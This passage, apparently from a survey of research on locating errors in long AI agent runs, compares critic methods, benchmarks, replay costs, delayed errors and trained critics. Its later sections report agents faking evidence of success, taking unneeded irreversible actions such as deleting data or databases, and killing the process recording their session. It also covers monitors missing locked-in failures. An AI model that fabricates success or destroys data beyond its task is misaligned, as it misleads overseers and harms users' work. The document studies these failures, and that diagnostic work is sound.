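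Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT only on Who&When. Its best scores were 46.0% on the short logs, with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on the long ones, with DeepSeek V3.2. The link labels contributed only part of this performance. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing them lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the short logs and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the long ones, a difference of about six short logs and two long ones. Removing the layered summaries lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on the short logs and 5.0 on the long ones.

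CHIEF, introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turns the log into a graph of causes and effects, then works backwards from the failure. It compares the run with a "virtual oracle", used in place of a known correct answer. The paper acknowledges that an invented link in the graph can mislead the diagnosis. In tests by Rafi and colleagues, FALAT beat CHIEF on both sets of Who&When logs with all three models.

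Checking a step against an explicit rule can reveal an error without a map of the whole run. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate constraints, check them at each step and record each violation with its evidence. A model then reads this record and chooses the critical step. This would suit the airline run, where the offer at step 25 breaks an explicit policy, but not the lodging error, which breaks no rule stated in the log. The paper reports that AgentRx located the critical step 75% better on average than earlier methods, presumably in relative terms. Its benchmark has 170 annotated runs from 11 kinds of task.

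The results for CHIEF and AgentRx have not carried over well to other data. Qi and colleagues ran the official code for both with Qwen3-235B. CHIEF averaged 18.8% and AgentRx 23.1%, while a direct prompt to the same model averaged 25.7%. CHIEF's developers had tested it only on Who&When. It scored slightly above the direct prompt on that benchmark's long logs but below it on all five sets from other sources. On the coding runs, CHIEF located 2 of 86 errors. AgentRx located 5, although most decisive errors in coding runs contradict the task's instructions, which explicit rules should catch. Qi and colleagues developed TrajDebug, a rival method, and tested with only one model, so other settings might give better results.

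*SAFARI* (2026) gives its critic tools to read and search parts of the trajectory instead of loading the whole record, and a short-term memory for keeping findings between searches. In the travel-planning run, a critic could search for the name of the flat in the final itinerary and find the recommendation at step 83, the note at step 74 and the original search result at step 72. It could then read those steps in full, but it would still have to question the unit of the price.

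Active search seems to help most when the logs are long. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* compares Continual Search, a method that keeps looking for evidence against its current explanation, with asking the model to reconsider. Continual Search did consistently better on TRAIL and TELBench, which had the longest logs in the test. On the shorter AgentRx and Who&When logs, the model's first attempt had already covered most of the evidence.

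### FALAT's conflicting scores

Zhang and colleagues found that FALAT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash located only 2.8% of the errors in the full LongRCA Bench, the lowest score of the six methods they tested. On LongRCA-Mini, FALAT located 2.5% with the same model and 18.0% with Kimi K3, so the smaller set of runs doesn't explain the higher score. The table shows FALAT's results on LongRCA-Mini's 200 runs with all five models.

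| Model | Whole log, exact step | FALAT, exact step | FALAT, within five steps | Share of FALAT's near answers that were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 60% |

The score varies with the model, but a weak model doesn't fully explain the low result. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at reading the whole log, yet scored more than four times as high with FALAT. DeepSeek-V4-Flash can also run FALAT successfully on shorter logs, scoring between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. That roughly matches the scores Rafi and colleagues published for FALAT on Who&When, which work out to 35% to 40% over all 184 logs, depending on the model.

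The last column suggests a more specific problem. On LongRCA-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often reached the right part of the record but then usually named the wrong step. Only 14% of its answers within five steps of the label were exactly right. That share was about half or more for FALAT with four of the models, and between 49% and 59% in Rafi and colleagues' results on the long Who&When logs.

This also happened on short logs. In the shortest third of the VitaBench logs, FALAT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within five steps of the error in 19 of 36 runs but named the exact step in only 2. If those 19 answers had fallen at random among the 11 positions within five steps of the error, about 2 would have been exact. The same model found the exact step in 14 of the 36 runs when it read the whole log.

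A mistake in step numbering could produce this pattern. FALAT's description numbers steps from 1, while LongRCA Bench numbers them from 0. However, a fixed shift in the code should have affected the other models too, unless their runs used a different version. The model may also have confused positions within a block with positions in the whole record. Zhang and colleagues give no explanation. Plotting the predicted step minus the labelled step for each run would probably show whether the answers were shifted.

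Until someone does this, 2.8% is weak evidence against tracing dependencies. The scores of 11% to 18% with the other models better indicate how well FALAT works on long records. They are still well below its scores on Who&When, which may be partly due to the method itself, since Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT can miss links between distant steps because it processes each block separately. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the five models at reading whole logs, FALAT scored three points lower than whole-log reading. FALAT may therefore help most with models that read long records poorly.

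### Changing a step and rerunning the task

FALAT uses a model to judge from the text whether correcting a step would have saved the run. TrajErrBench's human labels rest on the same kind of judgement, since Qi and colleagues did not require annotators to correct the step and rerun the agent. A high score therefore means that a critic's answers match people's judgements about what would have happened.

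Replay directly tests whether a suspected step caused the failure. A developer restores the agent and its environment to the point just before that step, replaces the step with a correct one and lets the agent continue. If the agent's chance of success is p when it continues from the original step and p′ when it continues from the corrected one, the effect of the step is p′ − p.

If the agent and the environment always behave the same way, one rerun is enough. The recorded failure shows that p = 0, and the rerun shows whether p′ is 0 or 1. Most agents behave somewhat randomly, so the developer has to rerun both versions many times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 23 reruns of each version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 reruns of each.

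Testing three suspects with 23 reruns of each version takes 138 reruns. In LongRCA's coding runs, an average of 215 steps follow the labelled error, so diagnosing one failure would take about 30,000 agent steps. At ten seconds per step, that is more than 80 hours of running time, although a developer could run many of the reruns in parallel. Testing every step of a 287-step run once would take about 41,000 agent steps.

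Restoring the environment can be harder than paying for the reruns. A developer can save copies of a code repository and its container, but can't take back an email or reset a public website. Without a saved copy, the developer has to repeat all the earlier actions and hope they produce the same results. So Qi and colleagues regard replay as a method for deterministic environments.

The result of a rerun also depends on how the developer corrects the step. In the airline run, the developer might correct step 25 to state only that both flights must be in the same cabin. If the correction also included advice on which option the customer should choose, the rerun might succeed more because of that advice than because the error was removed. Some steps can't be tested separately. The lodging agent wrote steps 73 to 77 in a single output, so a developer who corrected step 73 would also have to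 decide what to do with the other four prices before the agent could continue. Replay could show that the output as a whole caused the failure, but the choice between steps 73 and 74 would depend on which prices the developer corrected by hand.

Another option is to compare many runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues describe FAMAS, which reruns failed tasks and ranks actions by statistics from all the runs. This doesn't require writing a correction, but it gives weaker evidence about causes, since an action may be common in failed runs because agents take it after something has already gone wrong.

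A practical compromise is to have a critic suggest a few steps and replay only those. Besides producing training data for critics, replay could also test the benchmarks. Researchers could take a sample of coding runs with saved environments, correct the labelled step in each and count how often the agent then succeeds. They could do the same for steps that critics chose but that didn't match the labels, since some may be real causes that the annotators missed.

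## Errors whose effects appear long after their cause

An agent can make an error at step 10 that causes no visible trouble until step 200, or until after the run is over. Three delays are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues measured the number of steps from the error to the end of the run on LongRCA Bench. A study of terminal agents measured the number of steps from the error to the first visible sign of trouble. The third delay is the time until harm appears outside the record, such as when someone needs a file that the agent deleted. None of the studies described here measures this, though one counts actions that could cause such harm.

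The claim that delayed errors escape detection has only partial support. On failed website tasks, critics are less likely to find an error when more steps follow it, but other tasks don't show the same pattern. A model that watched terminal runs in progress missed most of the failures that were already past recovery. A direct test would compare critics' accuracy on finished runs by how long each error took to show, but these studies don't include one. Most methods for tracing errors start from a failure, so they have nothing to trace in a run that passed its tests.

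### Steps between the error and the end of the run

In LongRCA Bench, the root-to-end distance is the number of steps that follow a run's decisive error. It equals T − 1 − r for an error at step r of a run with T steps, numbered from 0. The median distance is 48 steps, and 28.4% of runs have a distance of more than 100. The mean ranges from 27 steps in the website runs to 215 in the coding runs. In the website runs, the error comes just after the middle on average.

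Zhang and colleagues sorted the runs within each source by this distance. The terminal runs were too few to divide. The table gives exact step accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for whole-log reading, binary search and RCTA.

| Source | Steps after the error | Runs | Whole log | Binary search | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 2–9 | 49 | 28.6% | 2.0% | 46.9% |
| | 16–33 | 62 | 21.0% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
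| | 34–62 | 66 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Travel planning | 0–16 | 227 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| | 17–87 | 229 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 18.8% |
| | 88–470 | 229 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| VitaBench services | 0–17 | 38 | 7.9% | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| | 18–34 | 35 | 40.0% | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| | 35–97 | 35 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Coding | 13–137 | 43 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| | 138–234 | 42 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
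| | 235–605 | 43 | 4.7% | 2.3% | 30.2% |

On website tasks, whole-log reading found 14 of the 49 errors closest to the end of the run and 3 of the 66 farthest from it. That drop is too large to be chance. Longer runs probably don't explain it either, because 145 runs in LongRCA Bench have exactly 63 steps, and most of those are probably website runs. A website error with more steps after it therefore usually came earlier in a run of the same length.

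Part of the drop may occur because a method tends to favour steps in one part of a run. No website run has its labelled error 10 to 15 steps before the end, so the closest errors all fall within a band of eight steps. A critic that favours late steps would do well on those errors. With binary search, this model tended to choose the earlier half, and the trend on these runs was reversed: it found one of the closest errors and six of the farthest.

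On travel planning, accuracy did not fall steadily with distance. Whole-log accuracy stayed between 3.5% and 5.2%, and RCTA did slightly better on the most distant errors. If answers within five steps count as correct, whole-log accuracy rose with distance, from 10.1% to 20.1%. On VitaBench, all six methods did best on the middle group, a result Zhang and colleagues don't explain. On the coding runs, RCTA's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 30.2% as distance increased. However, runs with more steps after the error probably also have longer logs, and RCTA did worse on long logs too.

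Even a consistent fall wouldn't show that critics miss errors that stay hidden. Suppose an agent breaks a configuration file at step 50, gets an error message at step 51 and then spends 200 steps on repairs that don't work. The root-to-end distance is about 200 steps, but the error was visible after one. In the travel-planning run with the mispriced lodging, 149 steps follow the labelled error, and no step includes a report that the plan is over budget. Zhang and colleagues caution that the distance measures later activity, not the time to an observable failure.

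### Steps until the first visible sign

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the delay between an error and its effects in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. The runs come from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three agent frameworks. In each run, annotators marked the decisive error, the point of lock-in (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first observable sign of the error, such as a failed check.

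The median run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that visible signs typically appear around ten steps after the decisive error.

However, the difference between two medians can be far from the typical gap within a run. The median steps for the error and lock-in are five apart, yet the median gap between the two events within a run is one step. Zhao and colleagues don't give the median gap between the error and the first sign, so the typical delay could be well below or above ten steps.

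The median of 16 also appears to leave out runs that never showed an observable error signal. In another part of the study, 72% of failed runs had such a signal. If the other 28% never showed one, the medians understate the delay across all failed runs. The sample excludes runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and some of those may have had long delays.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent outside the repository, but the agent took the empty output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. The mistake stayed hidden until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work with Git and got an error because it wasn't in a repository.

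The error might have become visible much earlier. At step 6, the agent ran a Git command to create a branch, which normally produces the same error message outside a repository, but the published record shows no output. How long an error stays hidden can therefore depend on what the agent's software captures as well as on the error itself.

The agent's behavior after lock-in strongly affects how long the run continues. In 18% of failed runs the agent soon gave up, with a median of 2 steps left, while in 24% it kept repairing the wrong problem, with a median of 21 steps left. Two runs with the same error and the same delay before a visible sign can therefore have very different root-to-end distances.

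An error signal also doesn't help unless the agent acts on it. Signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Annotators agreed closely on the three steps, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, far above the agreement on other benchmarks. However, they were checking drafts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement, and a weighted kappa can give partial credit for answers that are close.

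### Detecting a failure while the run continues

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect a failing run in progress. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The model's reports of lock-in were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had locked in.

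The next table gives the share of locked-in failures that it recognized when given only the task's name and when also given the task's core requirements.

| Type of error | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All types | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Giving the monitor the requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked normal. An agent that ignores a requirement can still work competently throughout, so a monitor without the requirement has no basis for flagging the error. Some errors therefore go undetected because the monitor lacks information that developers can often supply.

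Zhao and colleagues asked the monitor whether the run had already passed lock-in. Before that point the correct answer is no, so even a perfect monitor would have had no lead time on this test. The median warning came at lock-in, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures earlier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the monitor lacks foresight, but their question didn't test for it. To measure early warning, they would need to ask whether the agent had already made a decisive error.

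Even an early warning might have little time to help. In 39.1% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, and only 239 runs (about 20%) had more than ten steps between the two. But lock-in means only that the agent didn't recover by itself. In the website run, someone could probably still have saved the work by pointing out the wrong directory at step 10.

The monitor's low recall is good evidence that it misses many errors while a run is in progress, but not that delay is the cause, because Zhao and colleagues don't compare recall before and after the first visible sign of an error. Their annotations would also allow a direct test on finished runs, in which researchers give a critic all 1,184 complete records and compare its accuracy on errors that showed quickly with its accuracy on errors that showed late.

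*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) comes closer to comparing recent errors with older ones. Its benchmark has 10,626 cases in which an agent that can run several tools at once must diagnose what went wrong and revise its plan. The error comes from the previous round in the easier cases, while in the harder ones errors have spread across several rounds or new errors have added to them.

Diagnosis scores were 1 to 6 points lower on the harder cases for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored slightly higher. GPT-5.2 fell from 81.8 to 80.8 and the small Qwen 3 8B from 57.1 to 51.1. These modest drops may not be entirely due to delay, because the harder cases can also contain more errors. Guan and colleagues inserted some of the errors themselves. Their scores also reflect the quality of the agent's reasoning, so they aren't comparable with exact step accuracy.

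### Failed runs that end on a correct step

A critic that starts from the end of a failed run may find nothing wrong there. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs are silent failures, which end on a step labelled correct. A figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5%.

It is unclear which runs these percentages cover. The caption gives 70.7% for software and 87.6% for terminal work, which match 183 of 259 runs and 726 of 829. Pooling the two groups gives the caption's overall figure of 83.5%. Both totals count the runs with a labelled mistake, including those that went on to solve the task.

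If the percentages come from those runs, the software figure may provide no information about failures. Agents solved about 186 of the 259 software runs, so solved runs could account for all 183 correct endings. The terminal figure is much more informative, because agents solved only about 157 of those 829 runs. Even if every solved run ended on a correct step, about 85% of the failed runs did too.

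If the percentages instead cover all failed runs, as the definition implies, they include diffuse failures, in which annotators marked no step as wrong. These runs automatically count as silent and make up 43% of failed terminal runs. Of the other failed terminal runs, about 78% end on a correct step. On either reading, silent failure is common in terminal work, and the evidence for software is weaker.

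The record can contain signs of the error even when the last step is correct. The labels don't cover the environment's response, and the last step may only submit the work. Zhao and colleagues found error signals in most failed terminal runs. The two findings are compatible, but they aren't independent because both teams took terminal runs from the same published collection, CodeTracer.

In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. It tried to use sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, but the system couldn't find it. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory under its home folder. Later it listed the access rules and found them all in place. The listing also showed the directory's location, so a critic that compared the output with the task could find the problem there, while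 one that looked only for error messages would miss it.

Rahman and colleagues also report that in 38.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never noticed it. A language model judged this from the agent's written reasoning, and Rahman and colleagues describe the result as directional. The share was 76% in software runs, which implies about a quarter in terminal runs. Yet agents recovered far more often in software runs, where tests could expose a mistake the agent had overlooked. Within each domain, agents that noticed their mistake solved the task about as often as those that didn't.

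An agent's failure to notice a mistake is also weak evidence that a critic would miss it. The agent may have been relying on a false belief when it read the later output, while a critic reads the finished record without having already adopted that belief.

### Harm in runs that passed their tests

Some actions do damage that the task's tests don't check for. Rahman and colleagues looked for these in all their runs, solved or failed, using a keyword search and language models as judges. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

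Most of these actions did not occur in solved runs that did lasting damage. Of about 1,150 solved runs, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged them. In one run, the agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. In another, it killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

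Terminal-Bench tasks run in containers, which researchers can discard afterwards, so the actual losses were probably small. The audit measures how often agents take such actions under test conditions, but it can't measure how long the damage would go unnoticed elsewhere, because nobody later tried to use the deleted files.

A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions and found only about 15, presumably those with the most recognizable commands. According to the paper, the audit used a keyword search to propose candidates for a model to judge, which is hard to reconcile with a pattern search missing most of them. If the candidates came mainly from keywords, the audit may have missed other unsafe actions, and the true number could be higher.

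### Searching when no failure is recorded

Most methods for tracing errors backwards must start from a failure. FALAT begins with the wrong final answer. Under Who&When's definition, no step in a solved run can be a decisive error. A critic that must name the cause of a failure may still give an answer for a solved run, but its task doesn't direct it to the harmful step.

A critic that reads forward looking for the first mistake doesn't need a failure to work back from. However, Traverse's annotators labelled 54% of the unsafe steps as correct. Traverse counts only mistakes that lead away from a solution, and deleting unrelated data may not do that. A critic could therefore match every Traverse label and still miss more than half of the unsafe steps.

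TrajDebug comes closer, because it keeps errors that caused an irreversible change. But if nobody wrote down that the data mattered, it may discard the error because it finds no contradicted text to quote.

A developer can ask the critic whether the task required each irreversible action, instead of asking what caused the failure. The critic can answer this without knowing about any later harm. In the run where an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment, the critic would only have to notice that the deletion was permanent and that the task didn't require it. It wouldn't need to know how important the directory was.

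Such a critic would raise many false alarms, because harmful solved runs are rare. If it caught every harmful run among the 1,150 solved ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about 23 harmless runs along with the 3 to 14 harmful ones, so between 12% and 38% of its flags would be right. A developer would still have fewer than 40 runs to check instead of 1,150.

False claims of success can also hide a failure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed terminal runs, usually at or after lock-in, though the benchmark's tests still marked those runs as failed. Rahman and colleagues found faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check for it. In those tasks, the log may still contain signs of the fabrication, such as placeholder code or a simulated result, and a critic can compare the agent's actions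 with its claims.

To find damage to files, a developer can also compare copies of the file system from before and after the run. This shows every file the agent deleted or overwrote, even through commands that look harmless, and the critic can check each change against the task. The comparison wouldn't reveal changes to a remote database or a message sent to a customer, so the critic would still depend on the log for those.

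## Training critics, and what located errors are used for

Prompted general-purpose models usually fail to locate the step where a long run went wrong, so researchers have begun to train small critics for the task. A developer could use such a critic to choose the best of several attempts, to give an agent feedback on what to do differently next time, or to guide it while it works. Experiments on all three uses report higher success rates, but few show that locating the error correctly caused the improvement.

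### Scout's training

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a critic with 4 billion parameters, on labelled software and terminal runs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, and kept all science runs out of the training data to test whether Scout could still locate errors in them.

The labels mark each step correct or incorrect but don't explain why. To get explanations, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and asked for an analysis that judged every step. They had the model rewrite the analysis until its verdicts matched all the labels. This produced 2,416 runs with explanations, and they used 1,904 of them for training.

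This procedure guarantees correct verdicts but not correct reasons. Unaided, Gemini 3 Flash found the first mistake in only 12.1% of Traverse's software runs, so it was probably often explaining an error it would not have recognized. Its reasons may have been plausible but unrelated to the real fault, and checking the verdicts wouldn't reveal that.

Scout then learned in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the analyses when given the runs. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four analyses of the same run and a program scored each against the labels. If the scores are r₁ to r₄, the advantage of analysis i is

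Â(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes analyses with a positive advantage more likely. The length limit was 8,000 tokens per analysis. That allows about 270 tokens per step for a run of 30 steps but only 40 for a run of 200, so Scout has little room to reason about each step of the longest runs.

### Scoring an analysis

The reward for an analysis is

r = 0.7 × S + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. S is the step score. On a run without mistakes, S is 1 if Scout calls every step correct and 0 if it flags any. On a run with mistakes, S is the recall on correct steps multiplied by the recall on incorrect steps.

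Rahman and colleagues explain why two simpler step scores fail. One would give credit only if the critic labeled every step in the run correctly. A critic that judges each step correctly 90% of the time, independently, would do this for a 30-step run only 4% of the time. All four analyses would therefore score zero in about 84% of cases, leaving Scout with nothing to learn from.

The other simple score averages the two recalls. Suppose a run has 24 correct steps and 6 incorrect ones:

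| What the critic does | Recall, correct steps | Recall, incorrect steps | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Calls every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches 2 errors, wrongly flags 9 steps | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Catches 4 errors, wrongly flags 3 steps | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

A critic that is just beginning to find errors (the third row) would score slightly higher under the average if it called every step correct, but under the product it would then score zero. The product also has a weakness early in training, when all four analyses may miss every error and score zero. In that case, the verdict term still rewards any analysis that correctly concludes the run contains a mistake.

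A critic can still do fairly well over the whole training set by marking every step correct, because this earns the full reward on clean runs. Since 1,328 of the 2,416 runs are clean, it would average about 0.55. The comparison within each group of four discourages this, because on a faulty run any analysis that catches an error scores higher than one that catches none.

The reward also gives no extra weight to the first mistake. In the example run, a critic that missed the first mistake but caught the other five, without false alarms, would earn 0.88. A critic that caught only the first mistake would earn 0.42, although only this second critic would name the right step. Scout therefore learns to judge steps in general, and its ability to locate the first mistake is a by-product. A bonus for the first mistake would be easy to add.

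### Scout on unseen runs

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 held-out runs, 207 from terminal work and 51 from software. They report that it located the first mistake more accurately than much larger general-purpose models, without those models' bias towards flagging too much or too little, and that this carried over to the science runs. The size of its lead and the contribution of each training stage are uncertain, because they present the comparison as a chart and their tables give no exact scores for Scout.

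The test is also small. Only 133 of the 258 runs contain a mistake, so an accuracy of 40% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If about half of the 51 software runs are faulty, the margin for those runs is about 19 points. The 38 faulty runs in the science test are short, and general-purpose models already handle them fairly well, so they are weak evidence that Scout would transfer to long runs of an unfamiliar kind.

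### Labels from replay and inserted faults

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train AgenTracer-8B, a critic with 8 billion parameters, on labels that a program produced. Its dataset, TracerTraj, came from replaying failed runs and inserting faults with a program.

The AgenTracer paper reports that AgenTracer-8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. AgenTracer-8B may no longer lead, because newer models are much better at this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, named the right step in about half of the short logs without special training.

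Human labels vary between readers, and an inserted fault may look artificial or not cause the failure. Luck can badly distort replay labels. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of reruns whichever step the program corrects, and the real error is at step 10. A program that tests steps in order, with one rerun each, and labels the first step whose correction leads to success would stop too early 87% of the time. Requiring three successes out of three would reduce that to about 7%, but would require more reruns. An agent that rarely succeeds by luck needs fewer reruns.

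Scout's human labels cover every step and include more than a thousand clean runs, so Scout can learn what a run without mistakes looks like. A critic trained only on labels that mark one step in each failed run can't learn to report that a run has no mistakes. However, only replay tests whether a step affected the outcome, which is what a developer repairing an agent usually wants to know.

The published results don't show which source of labels produces the better critic. Scout and AgenTracer-8B differ in size and training tasks, and Scout looks for the first mistake, while the task in Who&When is to find the decisive one. A fair comparison would require training the same model on each kind of label and testing both versions on the same naturally failed runs.

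### Choosing among several attempts

When an agent attempts a task several times, a critic can pick which attempt to keep. Rahman and colleagues tested this on existing runs, about five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three for each of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
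|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Single attempt by GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |

On the terminal tasks, Scout beats a single attempt by the best agents by 8.4 points, or between seven and eight of the 89 tasks. The reported 90.2% may be an average over several rounds of choices, because a single round could score 89.9% or 91.0% but nothing in between. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices solved 390 tasks, compared with 387 for Gemini 3.0 Flash's choices and 384 for single attempts by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Differences of three to six tasks out of 500 could easily be chance. On the science tasks of BixBench, where Scout chose among 16 attempts, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

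These gains came from ranking the attempts by the probability Scout gave to the whole run being correct. The ranking didn't use the step at which a bad run went wrong. Training on step labels may well have improved Scout's judgement of whole runs, but to test this, researchers would have to compare it with the same model trained only on whether each run succeeded.

Familiarity with the tasks may also have helped Scout. Its training data includes runs from Terminal-Bench and several versions of SWE-bench, including Verified. The researchers describe removing overlap with the training data from the 258-run test, but not from the selection tests. If Scout trained on other attempts at the same tasks, it could have learned what a correct solution looks like. The researchers attribute its larger gain on terminal tasks to the larger share of terminal runs in its training data, which would also fit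 this explanation.

### Feedback for another attempt

Located errors can also help an agent retry a task. Qi and colleagues used TrajDebug to diagnose failed runs by GLM-5.1, added the resulting feedback to the agent's instructions and reran the same tasks. The average success rate rose from 78.07% to 88.87%. This is a gain of 10.80 percentage points, given as "10.80%" in their paper, or about 14% in relative terms.

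They also tried feedback on new tasks, giving the agent all the diagnoses from a third of the tasks as a list of past failures and testing it on the other two thirds. Average success rose by 5.70 points. In both experiments, they compared their method with two simpler ones, letting a model reflect freely on the failed run and directly prompting a model to find the critical step and write feedback about it.

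The percentages imply 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, in addition to the 100 coding tasks, and the agent failed 57 of these 264 at first. Converted into tasks, the results look like this:

| Source of the feedback | Failed tasks solved on retry (of 57) | Net gain on new tasks (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| Free reflection | 20 | 2 |
| Direct prompt | 24 | 2 |
| TrajDebug | 28 | 10 |

Most of the benefit on retried tasks came without TrajDebug, since a direct prompt solved 24 of the 28. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second try without any feedback, but Qi and colleagues report no such retry. They set the models' temperature to 0, which makes repeated runs more alike but not necessarily identical. They also reran only the failed tasks, so the success rate could rise but not fall.

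A second comparison better isolates the value of identifying the right step. The same model wrote both sets of hints, and only the step it was told about differed. The agent solved 17 of the 57 failed tasks with hints based on the direct prompt's step, and 23 with hints based on TrajDebug's. This six-task lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if TrajDebug's hints solved every task that the direct prompt's hints solved. TrajDebug's hints did better in all three task sets, but this is weak evidence that better localization helps.

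The experiment on new tasks is fairer in one respect, because the feedback could also do harm. Success fell by one task with the direct prompt on airline tasks and by one with free reflection on retail tasks. TrajDebug's net gain of ten tasks is larger, but it would fall just short of statistical significance if the feedback had fixed 17 tasks and broken 7. The lists of past failures were also short. By the same arithmetic, they came from about four failed airline runs, six retail runs and nine coding runs.

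Zhang, Wang and colleagues report similar benefits from AgenTracer-8B, whose feedback improved the performance of MetaGPT and MaAS, two systems of cooperating agents, by 4.8% to 14.2%.

Another option is to restart the agent from just before its error, but this doesn't work if the critic names a step after the error. Qi and colleagues therefore also counted how often TrajDebug's answer fell on the labelled step or up to three steps before it. It did so in 50.2% of runs on average, but in only 34.9% of the long coding runs. The best direct prompts reached 44.3% and 25.6%.

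### Advice while the agent works

A critic that advises during a run can stop an error from spreading, but it has less information than one that reads a finished run. The steps so far don't show whether the run will fail, whether the agent is about to correct itself or whether a doubtful step will matter. Like a critic that reads step by step, it may therefore flag an error that the agent is about to correct, such as the flight search at step 9 of the airline run.

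False alarms also do more harm, because they change the run. If a critic had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting at each check, it would interrupt a sound 100-step run at least once 64% of the time when checking every 5 steps, and 40% of the time when checking every 10. But checking every 10 steps lets errors run longer before the next check, for an average of 4.5 steps instead of 2.

The task is easier in one respect, since a critic can give useful advice without finding the exact step where the trouble began. At step 25 of the airline run, a critic that noticed only that the offer broke the cabin policy would have had a chance to stop the agent before it tried to book at step 27.

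In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents every 5 or 10 steps. Each time, the critic reads the task, the run so far and its own earlier advice. If the record is too long, a program cuts out the middle. The critic then checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and gives evidence for any it finds. It ends with one or two sentences of general guidance. It is instructed to assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence otherwise, because needless interventions make agents second-guess themselves.

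The small critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. In an analysis of 132 pieces of advice, the 4-billion-parameter critic usually agreed with its teacher about which kinds of error were present, but its guidance was both correct and specific only 29% of the time, compared with 67% for the teacher. More than half of its guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague. In a second stage, the 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten pieces of advice at each check, a model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the critic to prefer the best.

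The next table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that each agent solved. Only the 4-billion-parameter critic went through the second stage.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% | – |
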